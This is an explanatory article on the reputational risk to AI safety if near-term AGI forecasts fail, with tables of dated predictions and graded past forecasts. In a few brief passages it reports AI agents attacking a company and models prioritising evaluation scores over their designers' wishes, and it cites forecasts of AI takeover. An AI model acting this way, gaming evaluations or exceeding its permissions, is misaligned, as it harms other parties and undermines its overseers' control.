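# Reputational damage to AI safety from failed near-term AGI predictions

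## The worry and how the damage would happen

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Experts do not agree that anyone has built it yet. Many of those who warn that AGI could bring catastrophe have said that it could arrive before 2030. AI safety is the research and advocacy that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It relies on people taking such warnings seriously, because regulation, outside testing and slower development require sacrifices now, while the worst harms lie in the future. Some members of the field therefore fear that if 2027, 2028 and 2030 pass without AGI, the public and politicians may decide that the warners were foolish and stop listening.

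In AI forecasting, a timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach some milestone. Careful forecasters spread their estimate over many years, and their median forecast is the year by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. Someone with a median of 2030 thinks the milestone is as likely as not to come after 2030. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which its author may not consider the most likely. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Readers can easily mistake the year in its title for a prediction.

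The choice of milestone causes much confusion. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term AGI because experts use it so differently, and prefers the openly vague "human-level AI". *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the AI commentator Zvi, lists half a dozen events that a timeline can refer to, including AI taking over AI research, an effect in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Years could separate these events, so the same prediction can fail on one reading and succeed on another. Frontier models are already superhuman at mathematics, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). People will disagree about whether that counts towards AGI before the same model can do a bookkeeper's job from start to finish.

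The people who warn about advanced AI include researchers such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, advocates such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, forecasters such as Kokotajlo, and laboratory leaders who think the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published two essays under the title *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, the second sets out what he thinks AI legislation should contain. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Executives who promise AGI without warning of any danger are not part of this group, though outsiders may miss the difference. Most researchers in "AI ethics" are not part of it either, because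 although they also want regulation, they tend to regard AGI as a distraction from present harms.

As of December 2026, most of the publicised dates are still in the future. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher (one that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human team without AI) to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Zvi, who shares their alarm, puts the chance of that somewhat under half and warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

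### The worry in its holders' words

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks from AI, set out the worry in 2023. Leading AI scientists and company heads had just signed public warnings, and political leaders had begun to respond. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this success might have come too soon. He guessed that AI capable of threatening human existence was more than ten years away, perhaps twenty or thirty, but press coverage was giving his lay colleagues the impression that it was close.

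Suppose he was right about that. By 2028 people would have enjoyed the benefits of ordinary AI and put up with its ordinary harms, perhaps worse than in 2023, but nothing close to extinction would have happened. The alarm of 2023 would look silly, much as many people remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of resource exhaustion, as a failed prophecy. Yet this might be just when the danger was becoming acute and leaders' support mattered most.

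Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew when AGI would arrive and that it was quite likely more than a decade away, and then to explain why the work had to begin anyway. He also wanted them to think ahead about the politicians who had spoken up and might later regret it.

In his argument, an impression of urgency would be enough to do the harm, even if no forecast strictly failed. Hinton had spoken of five to twenty years, a range that runs to 2043, so that forecast could not fail by 2028.

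By December 2025, the worry had come to focus on 2027. In interviews with MIT Technology Review that month, Toner feared that safety people with very short timelines were setting themselves up for a boy-who-cried-wolf moment when that year came, and that colleagues who had never predicted a near date would lose credibility too. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI risk, expected that if 2027 looked fairly normal, people who had taken the date seriously would feel that events had refuted their whole view. He was also tired of listeners assuming that he held short timelines, when his argument did not depend on them.

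Some sceptics of near-term AGI share the worry. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, blames talk of imminent AGI for making governments eager for unreliable technology and for drawing attention away from cybercrime and misinformation. He adds that when true AGI does arrive, people may ignore the warnings, like the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

### From a missed date to lost support

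For the damage to happen, somebody must publicise a date and the audience must hear it as firmer than its author made it. In autumn 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, left Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that hardly any of the coverage examined where these claims came from. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) appears to have merged the two statements into one forecast, by a single "whistleblower", of a more than 10% chance that everyone is dead by the next football World Cup. Hubinger's ten years had become less than four, in a column that was itself sceptical of such forecasts. One column is weak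 evidence about the press in general, but the date could have become firmer without any bad faith, just because a journalist shortened two posts into one sentence.

The date then has to pass without the milestone, and it has to be clear that the forecast failed. Loose definitions and conditions make this harder. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, so if governments or companies imposed a pause, the forecast would no longer apply and would not have failed. Forecasters also revise their dates, so there may never be a clear moment of failure. Most of the people interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a December 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, had lengthened their timelines slightly over the previous year; eleven months later Lifland and colleagues cut theirs sharply. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, a forum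 where much of the AI safety community talks, Valentine (2025) expected 2028 to arrive with timelines a little longer than people had thought and AGI once more just around the corner. Valentine borrows a friend's comparison with a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops, and asks the community to reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like 2025.

The audience also has to notice that a prediction failed. Few people keep track of other people's forecasts, and a revision on a blog reaches hardly anyone who heard the original, but opponents have good reason to publicize failures. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". None of the late-2020s dates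 predicted for AGI had arrived yet, which suggests that people in power can declare a forecast wrong before its date if doing so is useful to them.

Next, blame must spread from the person who named the date to everyone who shares the concern. This requires outsiders to see the people giving warnings as one group, and much encourages them to do so. Mother Jones describes a small world of nonprofits in which two of the people it quotes on near-term disaster, Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, are married to each other. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign Pull the Plug, groups people much more broadly. It includes Coxon and Hubinger with Bill Gates, who said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Mark Zuckerberg, who said that everyone would soon be working and shopping in the metaverse. If outsiders group people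 this way, any technologist's missed date counts against all of them. Jones writes for a campaign already hostile to the industry, so the article is an example of the charge but doesn't show how many people accept it.

Some of the best-known AI safety figures have tried to separate their case from predictions of when AGI will arrive. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, says in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case "isn't about imminence". Krueger's experience suggests that listeners do not always notice this distinction.

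For the damage to occur, blame must also lead to lost trust. People who never believed the warnings have no trust to lose, and those who believed them for reasons other than the predicted date may not be swayed by a miss. The loss has to come from people for whom the date was a main reason to believe, or who can judge a warning only by the record of whoever gives it. Most voters and many legislators are probably in the second group, since they cannot inspect a laboratory's models. Prospect objects that the public took Coxon and Hubinger at their word on the assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. People who trust warnings on that assumption have little reason to keep doing so after a conspicuous mistake.

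Finally, support for precautions has to fall along with trust, and at a bad time. Much of that support may not depend on forecasts, since a voter can want AI regulated because of lost jobs or misinformation. Politicians who tie their demands to near dates run a larger risk. After Wang's statement and a remark by Hinton that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, Representative Yassamin Ansari argued that action "can't wait until 2027", as Common Dreams reported. If nothing dramatic has happened by early 2028, her opponents will be able to quote that sentence against her.

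The damage would matter most if the forecasters were roughly right but two or three years early, because trust would have little time to recover before dangerous AI arrived. If dangerous AI is thirty years off, trust can be rebuilt by then, and if it never comes, the harm falls mostly on the reputations of the people who warned about it.

Even if each of the six steps is likely, the whole sequence may not be. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, all six would happen about one time in four. At 90% each, they would all happen a little over half the time. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Partial damage can still matter, since one important committee losing interest in a critical year could be enough.

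### Whether anyone would call the warnings foolish

Readers of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument quickly raised the main doubt about it. One replied that even if transformative AI was twenty or thirty years off, AI in 2033 would still be doing impressive things, with more clearly on the way, and few people would say that those who gave warnings in 2023 had cried wolf. Another thought this would hold even if research nearly stopped, because personal assistants, AI companions and automation would by then have changed so much of daily life. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that the first reply was a strong counter-argument and plausible to likely.

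Another reader thought that policy debates do not work like that. Most people who see impressive AI also benefit from it. If it has done no large-scale harm, they become less willing to admit that the risk exists, and somebody will say that the doomers cried wolf and delayed something wonderful. Training methods that keep today's models well behaved would make AI seem safer without providing evidence about later, more capable models. The reply was that as AI is used more widely, people will also see it involved in more accidents and abuses.

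In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, from November 2026, Hanania grants that those who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been correct, then uses this against those who predicted upheaval. He asks where the growth and job losses are, and how much longer people must wait for them. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published the same month, is also a sceptic, but he distinguishes the direction of AI from the speed and scale of the change. He thinks the strongest sceptical arguments bear only on speed and scale. In his view, people who expected superintelligence too soon could still be right about the direction, and collective decisions should give that a lot of weight.

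So the doubt is only half right, because even sceptics now say AI is impressive but still disagree about how much credit forecasters deserve. The reply to the doubt is also weak, since it depends on AI looking harmless, and AI looked less harmless in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which Mother Jones treats as a prominent example of models putting good evaluation scores above their designers' wishes. A forecaster whose 2027 prediction fails after events like that loses less credibility than one whose prediction fails after several years of nothing but useful chatbots.

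### Three meanings of crying wolf

In Aesop's fable, the shepherd boy cries wolf when he knows there is none, so the villagers have good reason to stop believing him, even though they lose their sheep as a result. Jones accuses the AI industry of something similar, which he calls "criti-hype": exaggerated self-criticism that advertises the power of a product. Evidence about what the speakers privately believe would support or undermine that accusation. A predicted date passing without AGI would do neither, because a warning can still come true even if the speaker was lying.

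A forecaster can be wrong without being deceitful. If someone sincerely says that AGI will probably arrive in 2027 and it doesn't, listeners may reasonably trust the next forecast less. How much less depends on how confident the claim was. Toner's worry about 2027 is mainly about errors like this and about who else they will harm.

A reasonable warning of an unlikely event is harder to score. Hubinger's estimate of a little above 10% leaves nearly 90% for survival, so humanity's survival to 2036 would not by itself show that the estimate was wrong. If ten warnings about unrelated dangers each gave a well-judged 10% chance, the probability that none would come true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An audience that counted each of those ten false alarms as an error would learn to ignore good advice.

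Critics have some reason to be suspicious, because a single decade without extinction can't disprove a 10% forecast, and nobody would be left to credit the forecaster if extinction happened. Outsiders can check the reasoning behind the number and the forecaster's record on smaller questions that resolve sooner. But the claim has often changed by the time it reaches them. Hubinger gave a probability over ten years, which The Irish Times reported with a much nearer deadline and Jones's article presented as a sales pitch.

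## Which AGI predictions carry dates, and how exposed each is

Anthropic made the most official dated prediction. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. In an earlier essay, Amodei had defined this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do anything a remote worker does at a computer, and can finish tasks lasting weeks on its own. Millions of copies would run at ten to a hundred times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic gave no probability. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but Amodei has also used words like "could", so Redwood Research assumed the company meant about 50%.

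Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* but gave no probability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 30% chance by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, of an AI that can train a better successor with no human involvement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2034.

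Some of the most alarming forecasts are about harm rather than the arrival of AGI. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as giving maybe a 20% chance that AI misalignment makes normal life impossible within a year. Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years. In the published lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) declines to put a number on "high" because he knows of no model or comparable class of events that could supply one. He was more specific about superintelligence in an interview, where Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving maybe a one in three chance of it within a year if development does not slow. The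 absence of a disaster will not settle whether these people were wrong about the speed of AI, since very capable AI could arrive on time and behave well.

| Speaker | Claim | Stated probability | Condition | Falls due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | None ("we expect") | None | Mid-2027 at the latest | Redwood Research |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | About one in three | No slowdown | November 2027 | Zvi |
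| Cotra, November 2026 | Extreme superintelligence within a year | None (some evidence "naively implies" it) | A simple extrapolation holds | November 2027 | Mother Jones |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life within a year | Maybe 20% | None | November 2027 | Wennerberg |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027; AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | "Likely"; 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown | End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
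| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI by 2027 | None ("strikingly plausible") | Recent trends continue | End of 2027 | *Situational Awareness* |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI trains its own successor without people | 30% by 2027, about 60% by end of 2028 | None | End of 2028 | The Decoder |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | None ("high risk") | None, but about 50% if companies build as fast as they can | November 2029 | Christiano |
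| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10% | None | September 2036 | Wennerberg |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | None | None | 2043 | Hinton's own statement |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None | No single date | Astral Codex Ten |
| Yudkowsky | Declines to give a date | – | – | – | – |

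As of December 2026 none of these dates has passed, although the "late 2026" part of Anthropic's window is nearly over. Two of Amodei's predictions about programming had earlier deadlines, which have passed. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and said it might be writing essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research judged that the 90% prediction had not come true, with some complications. In 2026 Anthropic said Claude was writing over 90% of the company's own code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

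Cotra made a smaller claim, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. According to The Decoder, she thought it plausible that AI would by then succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours. Because she called this only plausible, a miss would do little damage to her reputation. Anthropic's prediction has the next deadline, and Redwood Research would count it as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI is obviously not capable of the kinds of work that the definition implies, such as running AI research without people.

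Several AGI predictions expire in the last two months of 2027. The one-year forecasts of Christiano, Cotra and Shlegeris run out in November, and the AI Futures Project's and Aschenbrenner's dates follow at the end of December. Any journalist who wants to write about failed predictions that winter will have several to cite.

### How the AI Futures Project's forecast moved

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its lead author, Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that begins once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that his median had slipped from 2027 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians. Alexander suggested that readers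 treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four-fifths of imaginable futures would go more slowly.

A forecast's most likely year can come before its median because AGI could arrive forty years late but cannot arrive before today, and the late possibilities make the median later. In a later exchange, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's writers made the same distinction, saying that the story ran faster than the team's medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028. Few people outside forecasting know the difference. On the day of the launch, Patel interviewed Alexander in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, and Alexander described a story with AGI in 2027 and potentially superintelligence in 2028. He said that the team wanted to be right, and also that the median outcome for a forecast like theirs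 was total humiliation.

The forecast dates then moved later, before moving earlier again. The milestones also changed, so the rows below do not form a single series. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
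| Around New Year 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In January 2026, newspapers reported the move to later dates, and some treated it as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that drew on The Guardian, gave the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding was late 2029. He pointed out that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out and had since lengthened a bit.

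By April that had reversed, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward by more than a year in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because AI was getting better at long programming tasks faster than they had expected. They had estimated that the length of task AI could handle doubled every five and a half months, and they now estimated four to four and a half. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder from managing tasks that take a person three years to managing tasks that take one year. That change was a judgement about how hard the job was, so a sceptic could accept the measurements and still reject part of the revision.

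For August the group added a simpler method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, guessed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and assumed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

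The starting value for uplift can move the predicted date by a year. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought selection effects had biased the result downwards. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2, the same calculation needs 6.6 doublings and gives May 2029. Nobody outside the companies can measure present uplift well.

The ranges around the medians were also very wide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Halstead's range ran from January 2027 to January 2050. Three months later, the whole group thought a more demanding milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

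### The METR report of November 2026

The biggest reason for that change was a report by METR on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Four METR researchers worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training and computing power, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR published the report on 5 November.

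Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate was that the pace had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

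METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison. Anthropic employees said in Slack polls that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Researchers at the company still used AI mainly as an assistant. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in that finding and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the project.

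The public cannot check most of this. Zvi recounts that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster. OpenAI then released more detailed data about itself. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's.

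Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, since the pace was 1.9 times the old one and four-fifths of the increase was attributed to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues then projected the new trend forward in several ways. A straight-line projection of recent progress gave a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, while employees' own reports of their speed-up pointed to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7 multiplier gave a median of February 2027. They published in a hurry because the matter seemed urgent, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and could not settle why their August model had been so far off.

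Zvi was less impressed. He thought the report contained roughly what anyone who listened to the laboratories should have expected, and that people were correcting for having changed their minds too slowly. He puts the odds for 2027 at a little under half, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed down. He also advises readers to distrust any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027. He would therefore have much less to retract in January 2028 than Kokotajlo would.

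Christiano also said the findings from METR and Anthropic were his main reason for updating in the days before his interview with Patel. The forecasts for late 2027 are therefore not independent. If METR's multiplier is closer to 1.3, several prominent people may be wrong for the same reason, and people who thought these experts had agreed independently will learn that much of the agreement rested on one heavily redacted document.

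### Headlines and conditions

In its November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", the AI Futures Project forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 and gives a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher appeared in December 2027, that forecast would be right, but the explosion in the title would have barely begun. "After All" adds to the group's exposure because readers may think the group had predicted 2027 all along, when its members had mostly given later median dates.

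*AI 2027* has the same problem, because its title is easy to remember but can't convey a median of 2028. Yudkowsky thought the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. Kokotajlo has since said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better, and that he would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. One reply to Yudkowsky was that the title hardly matters. If AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the year against the team, and if it isn't, calling it "AI 2029" would not have saved them. That reply is persuasive for those two outcomes but overlooks a third, in which AI in 2027 is impressive but still far from what the scenario describes. In that case, the year in the title gives opponents an easy criticism.

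The group made a less exposed prediction in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It wrote that companies would probably build AI smarter than people in the next one to ten years, as Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports. This prediction can't be proved wrong before 2036, when the ten years end.

The words "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" are much less conspicuous than either title. The group had earlier been unclear about whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if everyone went as fast as possible. Its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for political delays, but some of its members assumed they did not. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* announced that all the group's forecasts would from then on assume the fastest technically feasible pace, which is slightly stricter than the November wording.

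The probability in a conditional forecast can differ greatly from the overall probability of the event. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 60% to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown big enough to rule it out. The overall chance of it arriving in 2027 is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. The forecaster can therefore honestly write "likely" about the event while expecting, all things considered, that it won't happen.

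People will also argue over what counts as "substantial". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. If companies held back training for three months in 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher appeared in February 2028, Lifland and colleagues could fairly say that their condition had not held, and a critic could as fairly reply that three months is not substantial. The group is also campaigning for a pause, so it wants its own condition to fail. If the campaign succeeds, the prediction will go untested, but most people who remember the title will not remember that it was conditional.

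### Six features of an exposed claim

Exposure is how much credibility a speaker stands to lose if a predicted date passes without the event happening. It depends partly on how near the date is. A minister who hears in November 2026 that something may happen within a year could easily still be in office when the year is up, but hardly anyone will check in 2043 what Hinton said in 2023. Exposure also depends on the speaker's confidence, since someone who gives a 20% chance has already said the event probably won't happen.

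Whether people can see that a prediction has failed depends on how clear its milestone is. The AI Futures Project defines its superhuman AI researcher by what a company would prefer to do with its staff, which outsiders cannot observe. Redwood Research expects employees could tell fairly easily whether AI had automated AI research, but the public might have to wait to find out if companies kept their strongest models to themselves. A vague forecast protects a speaker less from hostile critics than from honest ones, because hostile critics can choose whichever reading makes it look worst.

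Escape conditions protect a speaker only to the extent that the audience knows about them. The more people hear a forecast, the more its failure can embarrass the speaker. The speaker's association with the wider group determines how much of the damage spreads to others, including the majority of the AI safety community who, according to Mother Jones, still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

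Anthropic is exposed on nearly all of these counts. The period its prediction covers has already begun, it gave the date to the government in writing, and the quoted passage includes no condition that would excuse a miss. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. It sketched a 2026 in which Anthropic was on course, with research engineers working about five times as fast by September and AI doing virtually all research engineering by December. METR found that staff were still using AI mostly as an assistant in October, which does not fit that schedule well. Anthropic's best defence is that its definition is broad, so it can point to superhuman mathematics and claim that part of the prediction came true. Because Anthropic also sells AI and is preparing to list its shares, critics can dismiss a failed prediction as marketing, which would hurt the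 company but might do less harm to independent researchers.

The AI Futures Project is about as exposed, for somewhat different reasons. Its date is a few months later and depends on a real condition, and its members publish their full probability distributions, so a careful reader could not accuse them of hiding their uncertainty. But it is the best-known forecasting group in AI safety, it exists to make forecasts, and it has put 2027 in two titles. Wennerberg, who read the November post closely enough to quote it, describes the superhuman AI researcher as an AI that matches an employee of an AI laboratory, which is far below the group's own definition. If a fairly attentive reader understates the definition that much, people who see only the headline will probably interpret the term however they like.

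Christiano's predictions put AI safety's reputation at risk more because of who he is than because of what he said. He put the risk of takeover in the coming year nearer to 10% than to 1%, said that much of the risk lay beyond that year, and gave no probability for the next three years. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. None of these statements would be badly wrong if 2027 and 2028 passed quietly.

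But he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, formerly led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and has a reputation for caution that his hosts cited in advertising the lectures. If his predictions fail, people who trusted him for that caution may not know whom to believe. His time range has also widened. In his first lecture he spoke of meaningful risk within six to 12 months, but the next day the range was six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

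Hinton looks safe by comparison. His 2023 range is barely exposed, and his December 2024 estimate of a 10–20% risk of extinction covers thirty years. He is more exposed when he repeats other people's numbers. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that he called Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade not unreasonable. In November 2026 he said that he had been telling people AI might outsmart them within ten years, but that Christiano was now talking about the next 18 months, which he found terrifying. He added that he would repeat this to government leaders that Friday, when he was due to brief the heads of the 27 EU states in Dublin. The headline of Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) calls this an "18-Month Warning" that the "Godfather Of AI" was taking to them. If nothing dramatic has happened by the middle of 2028, those leaders may well remember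 the 18-month forecast as Hinton's.

Yudkowsky has tried to avoid making dated predictions. He has told colleagues for years to stop trading timelines, which he likens to astrological signs. Critics reply that he has implied a date anyway, through a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that runs to 2030 and a remark about children not living to see kindergarten. Because he is one of the most famous people in AI safety, failed predictions for 2027 would probably embarrass him as well as the forecasters who made them.

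## How the forecasts made so far have scored

The AGI predictions for 2027 and later cannot be scored yet, but many older or smaller forecasts about AI can, and several people have graded them. Critics and defenders of AI safety both quote the results, and both tend to conflate three questions on which the record differs: whether AI improved as fast as forecast, whether it changed the economy as forecast, and whether it caused the harm that people warned of.

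### How fast AI improved

The most detailed grading is the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In it, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the actual pace of change in 2025 with the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario, for each quantity the scenario had put a number on. A score of 100% means on schedule, and 50% means half as fast. They averaged the scores within categories, then averaged the categories, and got about 65%. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. A plain average of the 15 predictions would have been 75%, but seven concerned computing power, and they did not want those to dominate.

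Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the actual best was only 74.5%. The length of coding task that AI could handle grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's model. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the team originally published, which contained an error, but people who saw that graph in April 2025 can fairly judge the team by it. The forecast for the speed-up of AI research scored just 17%. One of the scenario's writers told readers of Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start.

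In July 2026 the team changed its overall figure to "more like 75%", and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%. Some of this rise may come from a change in scoring, because the August version dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. The team also scores its own forecasts, though it publishes the spreadsheet. It admits some clear misses, such as the prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects. *AI 2027* was a fast scenario even by the team's standards, so progress at three-quarters of its pace is still fast.

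Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of results with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and himself. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Todd made his own formal forecasts on LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute has concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

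Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts from 421 people who answered an online survey around the start of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were roughly right, but they underestimated revenue by half.

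| Measure | Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | Todd |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
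| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, annualized | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | Survey: 1.1 by end of 2025 | 1.13 | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | Survey: 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Epoch AI |
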